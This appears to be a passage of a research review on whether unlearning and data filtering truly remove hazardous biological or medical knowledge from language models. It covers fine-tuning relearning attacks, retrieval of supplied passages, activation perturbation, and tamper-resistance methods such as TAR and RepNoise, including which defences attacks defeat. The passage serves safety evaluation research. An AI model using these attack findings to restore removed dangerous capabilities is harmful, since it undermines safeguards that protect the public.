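O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list about biological threats, which was about 8 to 9 percent of all documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on biology questions. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

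The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One safeguard in the comparison was circuit-breaking, which diverts a model's activations on chosen subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit-breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This test directly compares suppressed and missing knowledge in models with the same architecture, using text that contained little or nothing about biological threats.

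Filtering has weaknesses too. The filtered models could answer questions about a passage that contained the answer, so a search tool could supply what training had left out. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. Perturbing the activations also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but not when the models could not compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the perturbation taught the models how to take multiple-choice tests. They also caution that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that good training text may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

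### Teaching or uncovering

Fine-tuning a model on biology papers and then testing it on biology doesn't show whether the model recovered removed knowledge or learned it from the papers. Choosing the training text carefully may not avoid this problem. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning a model only on the material it was supposed to keep may introduce knowledge of the forgotten material, even if the model never saw that material.

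Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a control for the possibility that retraining teaches a model the facts again. They collected facts that nobody could infer from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They divided the facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. If the model answers questions about the fifth group correctly, it must still have held those facts, because the retraining could not have taught them.

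They used this method on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years of historical events, general exam questions, WMDP questions without near-duplicates, and the birth years of invented people. The model had learned the first three in its original training, and the researchers taught it the birth years by fine-tuning. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. Their measure was the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

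This recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method on the facts from the original training, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. For the invented birth years, it was high after RMU but below 35 percent after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to remove. Tests that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The birth-year result also depended on the data. In an earlier version of the dataset, where a few names appeared twice with different years, retraining did recover the information.

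A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because if each fact was hidden separately, retraining the model on some facts might not recover the others. The control also doesn't work for skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) offers related evidence from ordinary models. Models fine-tuned on some identifiers from a catalogue of gene functions also gave correct identifiers for terms that were not in the training data. Latent knowledge before fine-tuning was the strongest predictor of which of these terms they got right.

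### Reading a recovery rate

A model that never saw the facts still has a recovery rate above zero on a multiple-choice test, so other recovery rates have to be compared with that baseline. Deeb and Roger retrained such a model on the invented birth years, and its best accuracy on the held-out group was 31.2 percent. If the original model scores 98 percent, this accuracy corresponds to a recovery rate of 32 percent, so a rate just below 35 percent is compatible with complete removal.

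Subtracting this baseline makes the result easier to interpret. Let u be the original model's accuracy after retraining, r the unlearned model's and n that of a model that never saw the facts. The share of the hidden knowledge that retraining recovered is then roughly

(r − n) / (u − n).

The table works this out for two invented cases.

| | Unrelated facts | Facts that help predict one another |
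|---|---|---|
| Original model, u | 80% | 80% |
| Unlearned model, r | 70% | 70% |
| Model that never saw the facts, n | 30% | 65% |
| Recovery rate, r/u | 88% | 88% |
| Share above the baseline | 80% | 33% |

Both columns show the same recovery rate, but only the left one is good evidence of hidden knowledge. In the right column, retraining improved the model that never had the knowledge nearly as much as the one that had it removed. With 157 test questions, the remaining 5-point difference is also no larger than its standard error.

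Deeb and Roger ran one experiment in which they knew the facts were still in the weights. They taught the model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83 percent. With a baseline of 31.2 percent, retraining recovered about 78 percent of the knowledge. Retraining can therefore miss some knowledge that is still in the weights.

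### Counting tokens and steps

The number of training tokens separates the two kinds of model much less clearly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as an RMU model, and a model trained with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as many as the RMU model.

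The RMU model initially predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models, but it caught up sooner. Its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. So the shape of the learning curve was a better sign of suppressed knowledge than the starting score.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the measurement on models with about a billion parameters and applied RMU to an already filtered model. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, and adding RMU raised this to 0.15 million. Filtering had left little medical knowledge to suppress, so most of the extra 0.05 million tokens probably went to overcoming the suppression. A token count depends on both how much knowledge is missing and how hard the suppression is to overcome.

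These counts are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering had removed about 4 billion tokens from Glarou and Jaggi's training data, and 0.10 million tokens can't replace the facts in the removed text. The model probably caught up mostly by learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which makes their text easier to predict. *Deep Ignorance* tested for particular facts. The distance to "medical knowledge" can evidently differ by a factor of thousands depending on the test.

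The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to reach a given accuracy also depends on the scale of its weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, fine-tuned the *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP biology questions. After 293 steps, the unfiltered model answered 68.9 percent of the training questions correctly and the filtered model 58.5 percent. When they first rescaled the filtered model's query and key matrices in opposite directions, which doesn't change its answers, it reached 69.3 percent after the same training. Rescaling the unfiltered model increased the number of steps it needed to reach 60 percent from 125 to 225, more than the 150 that the filtered model needed without rescaling.

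The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for such rescaling. This conclusion goes further than their results support. Models can memorise training questions, and on new questions the rescaled filtered model scored 54 percent, compared with 60 percent for the unfiltered model. Scores varied enough between runs that this difference may be chance, but it may also reflect missing knowledge. The runs were also about 34 times shorter than those of O'Brien and colleagues. The experiment does establish that rescaling alone can produce a difference of 100 steps.

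The ordinary filtered model scored 45 percent on the new questions. Always choosing the longest answer gives about the same score on the full biology test, so a rise to 45 percent after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model contained any knowledge of the biology beforehand.

Rosati and colleagues also found the reverse in one case. A small language model from which they had scrubbed a task took 252 steps on average to recover it, while a model that had never learned the task took 75. They give an example of how a small change can give a model knowledge it lacks. Suppose a model outputs a·x, the inputs are 1 and −1, and the right output is always x. At a = 0 the model outputs 0 for both inputs, so it holds no information about the task. One training step of the right size sets a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

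### The length of the weight change

The norm of the perturbation is no better as a measure. Subtracting the vector that unlearning added to the weights restores the original model, so the length of that vector is an upper limit on the distance to the suppressed knowledge. A model trained on filtered data has no earlier version that knew the material, so it has no comparable limit.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier proposal that unlearning is harder to reverse when it moves the weights farther. In Llama-3.2-1B, the unlearning methods RMU and NPO moved the weights nearly the same distance, with norms of 0.77 and 0.75. After further training, a score for how much forgotten text the model could reproduce rose by 0.42 in the RMU model and by only 0.12 in the NPO model. Both weight changes were much smaller than the random noise in Gan and Isola's experiments,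 which would have a norm of more than 30 in a model of this size.

Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between the norm of the weight changes and the amount of forgotten material recovered was −0.36. It weakened to −0.10 when Chen and colleagues excluded the method they had designed. A score for whether the changes fell on weights that mattered more for the forgotten material than for the rest correlated more strongly with recovery, at −0.78 with their method included and −0.74 without it. These experiments used invented facts taught by fine-tuning, so the exact figures may not apply to knowledge from a model's original training.

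The number of training steps, the number of tokens and the norm of the weight change needed to produce correct answers can all be larger for a model whose knowledge was suppressed than for one that never learned the subject. Compression or training on unrelated text distinguishes the two more reliably, because these changes contain nothing about the subject and restore correct answers only in the suppressed model.

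### Unlearning made to resist tampering

Some unlearning methods train a model against simulated attempts to reverse them. The best known is TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced and tested against 26 fine-tuning attacks on its biology safeguards, each 500 steps long by default. Resistance varied when the attack changed only a small set of added parameters or used unfamiliar learning rates. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR held the biology score to 36 percent, by far the best result. But it also reduced the conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12, so the biology score may have stayed low because the model could no longer do much of anything.

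RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations that carry harmful content, did less damage. Deeb and Roger applied their control to a RepNoise model and tried many training settings. With the right settings, the model became as accurate on the held-out facts as the original model did after fine-tuning. RepNoise had made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that current defences added during safety training mostly fail when attackers can try many settings.

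An unlearning method can also try to increase distance directly, measured here in training steps. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones, partly to raise their condition number and so slow down relearning. A high condition number is supposed to mean a long distance here because it describes the weights, whereas for a behaviour that appears when a score crosses a threshold, it described the score and meant a short distance.

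*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two unlearning methods at points where they have reduced accuracy equally, then retrains both models on some of the facts and tests them on others. The model unlearned with the new method recovered less on both datasets. This is evidence that the new method removes knowledge more thoroughly, or at least hides it better. A count of steps could not have provided that evidence.

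Interventions during the original training can increase the distance more than filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi trained a model on filtered text but regularly added a step that made some of the removed medical documents less likely. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. They leave open whether it knew less about medicine or was only organised internally in a way that made medicine harder to learn. If distance measured only missing knowledge, no model should be much farther away than one that never read the material.
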